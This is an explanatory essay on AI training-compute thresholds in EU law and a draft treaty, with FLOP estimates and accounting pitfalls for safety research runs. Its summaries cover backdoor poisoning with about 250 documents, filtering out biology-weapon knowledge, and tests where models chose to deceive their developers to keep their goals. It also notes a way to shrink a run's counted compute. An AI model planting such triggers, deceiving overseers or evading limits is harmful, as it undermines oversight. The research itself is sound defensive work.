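# Large training runs for AI safety research and the risk of crossing a compute threshold by accident

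## What is a compute threshold, and what does it mean to cross one?

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. The European Union has written such thresholds into law, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid training above a fixed amount. These laws and draft treaties mainly target the companies that build the most capable commercial models. But some AI safety research also needs large training runs, and these runs use the same chips and arithmetic as any others.

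A hypothetical team works in a country that has joined a treaty limiting each training run to 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). The team has a method that stops small models from deceiving their users, and wants to know whether the method also works on a large one. It declares a run of 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. Near the end of the run the model is still improving, so an engineer lets training continue on extra data. The run finishes at 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations, 8 percent over the treaty limit.

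Now suppose the engineer stops the run on schedule, at the declared 9.6 × 10²³. Tests afterwards show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, which nobody on the team expected. This is a much worse problem than an accidental overrun, even though the team has exceeded no limit.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A current AI model combines its input with a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as an addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to set the parameters.

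This total is easy to confuse with the speed of the hardware, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at top speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the limit in the story would take about 5,000 chips running at that speed for a week, or 500 chips for ten weeks.

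For the commonest design of language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total with a pencil:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: about two operations to produce the model's output, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

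6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

If the team in the story had a 20-billion-parameter model and planned to train it on 8 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives the team's figure of 9.6 × 10²³. Training on another trillion tokens would put the run over the limit.

Training usually happens in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. Language models do this mostly by predicting the next token. Post-training is any later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score higher.

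People disagree about whether a threshold should count both stages, as EU law does. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning then added so little compute. It usually added around 1 percent of the pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That argument weakened within a year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put post-training at about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model specialised in reasoning, and admitted that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

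### Notification, prohibition and the three bands

Thresholds come in two kinds. A developer that crosses a notification threshold must report the run, seek approval for it or accept monitoring, but may continue training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of this kind at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Above a prohibition threshold, nobody may train unless an exemption applies.

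A regime that uses both kinds of threshold divides training into three bands. The clearest example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until someone knows how to build it safely.

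The draft treaty does not restrict training below 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, a later NVIDIA chip than the A100, would need about a week to reach that threshold, and in 2025 they cost around $500,000, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP fall in the monitored band. Developers must report these runs before they start and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors must approve each run. The treaty's technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if it objects to what it finds in them. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, although the technical body may grant a carve-out, a written exemption for a named kind of activity. The same sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

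The draft also sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. A safety team that continues training an older model could therefore break the rules with a tenth of the compute specified in the main limit.

Other proposals set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found first thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of these plans add a band between ordinary oversight and prohibition in which only a joint international laboratory may train models.

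The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on which one it is. A company that unknowingly crosses a notification threshold has missed a reporting duty, but it can still file late, perhaps with a fine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that discovers a run above the prohibition threshold must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised development in breach of the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, so a team that overshot by 8 percent would have to explain itself against that presumption.

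### Why regulators count compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it because compute has some convenient properties.

Developers can estimate a run's training compute before it begins, because the formula above needs only the planned size of the model and the planned amount of data. They also have a financial reason to estimate it accurately, since Heim and Koessler put the cost of chip time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $70 million. Erben and colleagues think that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts that the run will pass a threshold, though this figure is rough because they had limited public information.

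Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Large runs need many expensive chips, and an inspector who knows the number of chips, their running time, their speed and their utilization can multiply these and compare the result with the declared total. A cloud provider can help with this without seeing the developer's data or the model's design. Capability tests are more intrusive because the tester generally needs access to the model itself.

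A compute threshold is useful only because training compute is related to capability. As training compute rises, a model's loss, its average error at predicting data, falls in a fairly regular way, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. These empirical regularities are called scaling laws. Heim and Koessler describe a chain from compute to loss, from loss to capabilities and from capabilities to risk. Each link is imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want regulators to use it as a first filter and to apply finer tests to the models it catches. The EU already regulates large websites in a similar way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

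Later work broadly supports this modest defence. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly explains that lawmakers chose compute because it gives them an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is more critical because a growing share of AI systems' capabilities comes from computation used after training, when the systems are being run, and the EU threshold does not cover that. He still keeps training compute as a useful pre-screen.

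A notification threshold only needs to work as a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some effort on a report and some tests. A prohibition threshold relies far more heavily on the same crude measure, since a false alarm stops an experiment that would have hurt nobody. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They allow precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. A flat ban at a fixed number of FLOP fits badly with this principle, so its supporters need a further argument.

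### Why a limit on capability comes too late

Another argument for limiting compute is that developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft treaty, concedes that a limit placed directly on capabilities would be ideal, but a model that exceeded it would already exist by the time anyone knew. Someone may then steal or copy the model, and in the case that worries MIRI most, where the model can act against its makers, containing it may no longer be possible.

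Developers would find it difficult to predict capabilities directly from scaling laws. Companies use these laws to forecast a large model's loss from experiments on small ones, but loss does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or automate AI research. Someone would have to connect loss to test scores, and then test scores to abilities in the world, which is notoriously hard. The laws also assume that training methods and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

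Testing checkpoints during a training run can reveal a dangerous ability before further training strengthens it, but only after the model has acquired it. The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for the view that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that answers hard questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon.

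A team can track its total compute during training and stop before it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI thinks people are less likely to cross a compute threshold by accident than a capability threshold. But someone has to choose the limit, and MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes. It describes its own figure as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence, given the training methods that exist when the treaty starts. To improve the odds, it sets the limit well below the compute used to train the largest models that existed when it proposed the treaty.

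This seems a good argument for having some limit that applies before training. It is a weaker argument for any particular limit, and it does not show that a run below the limit is safe.

### Two ways to cross a line

A safety team might cross two kinds of threshold. The compute threshold is a number in a legal text. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, however much compute was used to train it, and where it lies is a matter of judgement. Passing from 9.99 × 10²³ to 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training changes the developer's legal position but not the model itself. Crossing the capability threshold is a change in the model, and it may happen without anything unusual appearing in the compute log.

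Scher and colleagues hope that the first line will protect the second. They want their caps to reduce the risk of an "unforeseen capabilities threshold being accidentally and irretrievably crossed". That works only as far as the two lines move together, and either crossing can happen without the other. The team from the opening could end up in any of four positions:

| | Model stays below the capability threshold | Model passes the capability threshold |
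|---|---|---|
| **Run stays below the compute threshold** | The run ends at 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP with the modest model that the team expected. | The run ends at 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model can break into well-defended networks. |
| **Run passes the compute threshold** | The run ends at 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a modest model. The team has broken the treaty and endangered nobody. | The run ends at 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model can break into well-defended networks. |

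Some real models belong in the bottom left cell. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both would exceed MIRI's limit, though MIRI did not consider even the stronger models of that time dangerous in the sense that concerns it. Similarly, Erben and colleagues think the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend raising it to 10²⁶.

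There is less evidence so far for the top right cell. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could present significant risks, but they treat this as a limitation of the measure and say little about specific cases. EU law also allows for this possibility, since the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk on other grounds even if its training compute never reached the threshold.

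## Why do safety researchers need large training runs?

Most safety experiments need little compute, and many involve no training at all. Researchers need large runs when they must control all of a model's training data from the first token, or when they want to know how a result changes as models grow. Since 2025, several published safety studies have used more than 10²² FLOP in a single run, the lower bound of the monitored band in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

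### Experiments on models that already exist

Much safety research starts from a finished model. Researchers test its behaviour or study its internals to find out how it produces its answers, which is called interpretability. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token and does not change the parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested its models on 4,174 questions in eight formats each, or about 33,000 prompts. If a prompt averages 300 tokens, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process them all, about a seventy-thousandth of the draft treaty's notification threshold. This computation would not count towards the threshold, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters.

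Fine-tuning does change the parameters, but the datasets are usually small. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. Tice and colleagues gave their models more extensive post-training. Its main stage used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it could have been 50 times longer without reaching 10²² FLOP.

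Researchers can use fine-tuning to find out whether an attacker can undo a safeguard, or whether a model can learn to refuse a new kind of request. They also use it to create dangerous models on purpose. All of these studies start with a model that someone else has already paid to pre-train.

### Questions about what a model has read

Fine-tuning cannot show what a model would have been like without some part of its pre-training data. A finished model has already learned from that data, and nobody has a reliable way to remove an ability afterward. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews the attempts and finds that current "unlearning" methods fail after an attacker adds a few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping the relevant material out of the pre-training data might work better. Testing this requires training one model with the material and another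 without it, while holding everything else constant.

Comparing commercial models is a poor substitute for controlled training runs, because the models differ in size, design and data at once. Several companies have said that they filter their pre-training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none has given precise details of what it removed or how it measured the effect.

The models in such a comparison also have to be large enough to have the ability being studied. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. Even then, only the 1.8-billion-parameter models allowed a useful comparison between filtered and unfiltered training, because the smaller unfiltered models did too badly on medical exam questions. If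 they followed the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, training each 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, worked at a larger scale. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards to these models after pre-training, and attackers can usually remove them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The team asked whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never read dangerous material.

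Their filter searches for 6,178 technical terms related to biological threats and flags any document that contains at least two. The strict version discards every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. A more lenient version uses a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1 percent to the compute of a training run.

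Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional writing. The 18 models the team released branch from only four long pre-training runs, one on unfiltered text and three on text filtered with different degrees of strictness. The team trained only until the unfiltered model could answer half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, so that they could spend the rest of their compute on filtering experiments. A much smaller run could have produced an unfiltered model that knew too little for filtering to make a difference.

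Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so the team dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones between 34 and 37 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. In a harder version that hides the list of options, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the most strictly filtered one 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Filtering hardly changed average scores on general knowledge.

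The filtered models withstood all 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not increase the filtered models' harmful knowledge.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attack that combined this with fine-tuning defeated all of the defences. The test also measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, so the study is better evidence that filtered models lack dangerous knowledge than that they are safe.

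The usual formula gives the compute of one full run:

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The team's own count was 3.14 × 10²² FLOP. Their software recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, which saved memory but added arithmetic. Both figures are above the draft treaty's notification threshold of 10²². One run used 128 H100 chips for about five days, and a $476,000 compute contract covered all the pre-training. By the team's method of counting, the released models took roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

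### Poisoned documents and the need for several sizes

O'Brien and colleagues could answer their main question with models of one size. Other safety questions are about size itself, such as how model size affects data poisoning.

An attacker who publishes doctored web pages may be able to plant a backdoor in any model that trains on them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack this way.

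*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote poisoned documents that each began with normal text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it after pre-training, without fine-tuning.

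The researchers pre-trained models of four sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of data. They tested each combination of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, which made 24 set-ups. They trained each set-up three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

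| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per run | 250 poisoned documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 0.00016% |

The attack succeeded with 250 documents at all four model sizes, but not with 100. To detect the gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size.

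Experiments at a single model size could not have shown whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. If 250 documents poison a model with 600 million parameters, either theory could be right, and researchers have to train a larger model to find out which. If the percentage had been decisive, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter models would have taken about 5,400 documents.

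Some follow-up experiments needed much less compute. The team took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pre-training for 300 steps, about 0.2 percent of the full run. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta gave the same pattern. These experiments extended the finding to new behaviours and stages of training, but the claim about model size still rests on the 72 models.

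Only nine of the 72 runs, those with 13 billion parameters, passed 10²² FLOP. They used nearly three quarters of the study's total compute of about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The nine runs with 7 billion parameters would also have crossed the strictest first threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in their review, 10²¹ FLOP.

The largest models dominate the bill because compute rises with the square of model size when the data grows in step:

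C ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

A model ten times larger therefore takes a hundred times the compute. Under this rule, a run reaches 10²² FLOP at about 9 billion parameters and 10²⁴ at about 91 billion. Testing whether 250 documents still poison a model with 130 billion parameters, ten times the largest in the study, would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is double the prohibition threshold in the draft treaty, so the run would need a carve-out.

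### Safety pre-training in 2026

Tice and colleagues, half of them at the research group Geodesic Research, worked at the same scale as O'Brien and colleagues. They suspected that a model trained on many articles and stories about AI systems misbehaving may learn that AI assistants act this way. To test this, they compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they used ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

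The team then described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31 percent, and adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9 percent. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51 percent. The good stories also helped on questions for which the team had written no matching documents, lowering the rate from 40 to 6 percent.

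After ordinary post-training, however, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so a team that stopped after pre-training would have misjudged that dataset. The stories of good behaviour still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The models were choosing between two written options, and they might act differently when carrying out real tasks.

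Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the formula. The team avoided one long run by reusing the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released. They also found that adding the good stories only in the last 10 percent of training gave most of the benefit with much less compute. Doing this from an existing model would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the notification threshold.

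LawZero, a non-profit laboratory led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, may need larger runs because it wants to build a different kind of model. Companies train current models to please their users, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this gives the models goals that nobody intended. LawZero's design centers on a predictor that learns only to describe the world accurately. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the design's core components "at scale". In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, part of which will pay for computing infrastructure, according to LawZero (2026). The July announcement gives neither a model size nor a FLOP figure, so it is unclear which band these runs will fall in.

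### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Researchers could avoid most large runs if experiments on small models gave the same results. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, although people often say they do not.

The poisoning result did hold for larger models. Tests on only the models with 600 million parameters would have correctly predicted that 250 documents were enough to poison models more than 20 times larger. There is also some evidence that filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data works at more than one model size. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues had already reached similar conclusions with a related method, using models of at most 500 million parameters.

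Other effects had the same direction in small and large models but differed in strength. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical knowledge their filter removed by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. When they removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, the unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth as much compute as their largest filtered models. This gap widened steadily with model size. Removing whole documents showed the same trend, but the gap reached a factor of only about 30. An experiment confined to small models would have shown that filtering works but badly underestimated how well. That error was on the safe side, but small-model experiments would also underestimate a danger that grows with size.

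O'Brien and colleagues also report a safeguard that failed. Anthropic's alignment team had shown in a proof of concept that training on synthetic documents can change what a model believes. To use this as a safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They concluded that the technique is hard to use at scale. But they did not run the same experiment on a series of model sizes, and they suspected that their documents and their test were partly to blame. Their result is evidence that a promising technique can fail in a larger project, but only weak evidence that model size was the reason.

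Researchers can easily mistake some other difference between two studies for an effect of model size. Research on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made the model easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite for biology in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They think the subject matter explains the difference better than size does. To help with a biological weapon, a model needs precise facts that come from a small part of its training data, but it needs no particular facts to be toxic.

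I don't think this evidence shows that small experiments are generally misleading, but researchers cannot tell beforehand which of their findings will change with model size, and the only sure check is to train a larger model. Even the studies described here cover a limited range of compute. DeepSeek-R1 took about 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the poisoning study, and nobody has published a series of poisoning experiments that extends to that scale.

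The table below shows which band each type of experiment falls into under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last row is the hypothetical extension of the poisoning study.

| Type of experiment | Typical compute per run | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or interpreting an existing model | About 10¹⁷ FLOP for a test with thousands of questions | None, since no training takes place |
| Fine-tuning an existing model of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Unrestricted |
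| Pre-training a series of small models, up to about 2 billion parameters | Up to about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Repeating the last 10 percent of pre-training on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Pre-training a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters from scratch | 6 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²² FLOP | Mostly monitored |
| Pre-training a model of 130 billion parameters from scratch | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited without a carve-out |

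## How can a training run exceed a compute limit by mistake?

A team can exceed a compute limit by accident because the run grows after planning, or because the team and the regulator count its compute differently. The total depends on dozens of choices about which operations to include.

### A run that outgrows its plan

Suppose a safety team must report any training run above 10²² FLOP. It plans to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, and the usual formula gives:

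6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

A team might plan a training run of 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is 23 percent below a threshold of 10²² FLOP, so the team does not report the run. Near the end the model is still improving, so the team trains it on 25 percent more data, which brings the total to 9.6 × 10²¹. The model then turns out to be poor at following instructions, so the team adds a reinforcement-learning stage of 10²¹ FLOP. The total is now 1.06 × 10²², 6 percent over the threshold. If different people run the two stages, each may see only a budget that is under the limit.

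Reinforcement learning is harder to budget for than pre-training because the model generates its own training material by attempting tasks. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and training on it takes about six, so 10²¹ FLOP covers roughly 16 billion tokens of attempts in the example. The usual formula counts only the training operations, so a team that applies it to those tokens misses a quarter of the stage's compute, and more if it generates attempts that it never trains on. The stage in the example uses about 10 percent as much compute as pre-training, roughly half the share that Erben and colleagues gave for DeepSeek-R1.

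The rules determine whether the stage counts toward the total. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as work on the same model, and counts all the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a different rule in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, for a US executive order that is no longer in force. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found that performance improved measurably, by about 2 percent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent. Under their rule, the team in the example would stay under the limit, but a slightly longer final stage would count in full and raise the total from 9.6 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²².

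The draft treaty is unclear about whether to count a model's training stages separately or together, and either reading seems defensible. Scher and colleagues define pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but they also define post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". By that definition, the team has completed two runs, of 9.6 × 10²¹ and 10²¹ FLOP, both below the threshold. Elsewhere they say the limit applies to total training FLOP, which suggests that an inspector should add the stages together.

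A team can also miss the reporting deadline by mistake. The draft treaty requires a report before training starts, so once an unreported run grows past 10²² FLOP, it is too late to comply. Developers who do report can make small changes that the treaty's technical body has approved in advance, although the draft does not define "small". The European Commission addresses growth more directly by expecting a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during and after training. A team that did this would notice the problem before starting reinforcement learning.

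### Computation that the formula leaves out

Safety teams also train on text that other models have written, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories about well-behaved AI systems. Suppose the team in the example has a model with 70 billion parameters write 20 billion tokens of such stories, keeps the best tenth and includes them in its 160 billion training tokens. Training on the 2 billion tokens it kept takes only about 10²⁰ FLOP. Writing all 20 billion takes nearly thirty times as much:

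2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

If this counts, the original plan comes to 1.05 × 10²² FLOP without any extension or reinforcement learning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold, and so does the compute spent on the discarded stories. It would not count if the stories were publicly accessible, because a developer may not be able to tell such text apart from the rest of the public internet. The team could take 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP off its total by putting the stories online.

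The guidelines also set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so a developer can have two correct compute totals for the same model.

Neither total includes the compute used to train the model that wrote the stories. This matters most in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* distinguishes the compute used to train the student, train the teacher and produce the teacher's output, and finds that policies typically count only the first. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for reductions in compute of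 up to about tenfold when they assess such models. A regulator might then treat a student trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP as a model of 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Another hidden cost comes from recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Recalculating everything adds about two operations per parameter per token, and the six in the formula becomes eight:

8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.02 × 10²² FLOP

If recalculation counts toward the limit, the original plan crosses the threshold without any extra tokens. This is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues included recalculation in their own count. Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the number of mathematical operations done, which appears to include it too. The European Commission leaves it out.

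Hardware failures also cause repeated work. When a chip fails, the team usually restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. In a two-week run with a checkpoint every six hours, a failure loses three hours on average, or just under 1 percent of the run, so about eleven failures would add 10 percent. The Commission's guidelines do not mention these lost steps. The Commission would probably not count them, since they contribute nothing to the final model, but a literal reading of the draft treaty would include them. The formula also omits them, because it counts only the tokens in the training plan.

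### Mistakes in the estimate itself

A team that knows its model's design can count operations directly. The alternative is to work from chip time, as an inspector would:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is a chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the utilization, the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. U is the least reliable input. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends assuming 30 percent for large language models, while the European Commission's worked examples assume 50 percent. The team's original plan would take about 5,400 hours of H100 time at 40 percent utilization. For the same chip time, assuming 30 percent would give 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and assuming 50 percent would give 9.6 × 10²¹.

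A chip's top speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A team that trains in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit speed in its calculation will report about half the true total, unless it has also overestimated utilization enough to offset the error.

The number format can also affect how much each operation counts. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues use either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore still counts as one operation, but a 32-bit operation may count as more than one. They don't say how to convert operations between formats, but their draft weights operations by the number of bits when it measures the capacity of chips. If inspectors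 did the same for training runs, each 32-bit operation would count twice, and the original plan would come to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

A team can also misapply the formula if its model uses only part of its parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many specialised blocks. For a model that has 40 billion parameters but uses 8 billion for each token, P should be 8 billion. Using all 40 billion would give 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, five times too much, and lead to an unnecessary report. A team can also underestimate its compute if it bases the estimate on a design with few active parameters and later switches to one that uses more. The formula also omits the compute used to relate the tokens in a passage to one another. The Commission treats this as negligible for large models, but it grows with the length of the passages, so a team training on very long documents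 needs to add it.

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they believe to be accurate within 30 percent, although it wants the figure reported to two significant digits. An estimate of 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP could therefore describe a run of up to 1.25 × 10²². The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has a stricter standard for shortcuts in the calculation, which must change the total by less than 5 percent. Even a 5 percent error could put this run over the limit.

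### When several runs count as one

Researchers often train the same model several times from different random starting points, called seeds, to check that a result is not a fluke. Five repeats of the original plan take 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. None needs a report if a regulator counts them separately, but if it adds them together, the team has used nearly four times the threshold. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained each of their set-ups three times, and three of their runs with 7 billion parameters add up to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, although each is below 10²².

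The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches" in its definition of a training run. In these searches, a team trains many trial models with different settings, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the parameters, and keeps the best settings. Forty trials of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each would total 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so a team could cross the threshold before starting its main run. The definitions do not mention repeats with different seeds, which are not a search for better settings, so it is unclear whether those repeats count as one training run.

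Adding up the compute of five repeated runs makes little sense as a measure of danger, because each model learns only from its own run and the repeats don't make any of them more capable. But averaging the parameters of several trained models can produce a better one, and the European Commission then counts the training compute of every model that went into it. The team could finish five runs that were each below the limit, later decide to average the models, and end up with one that counts as 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, with almost no additional computation.

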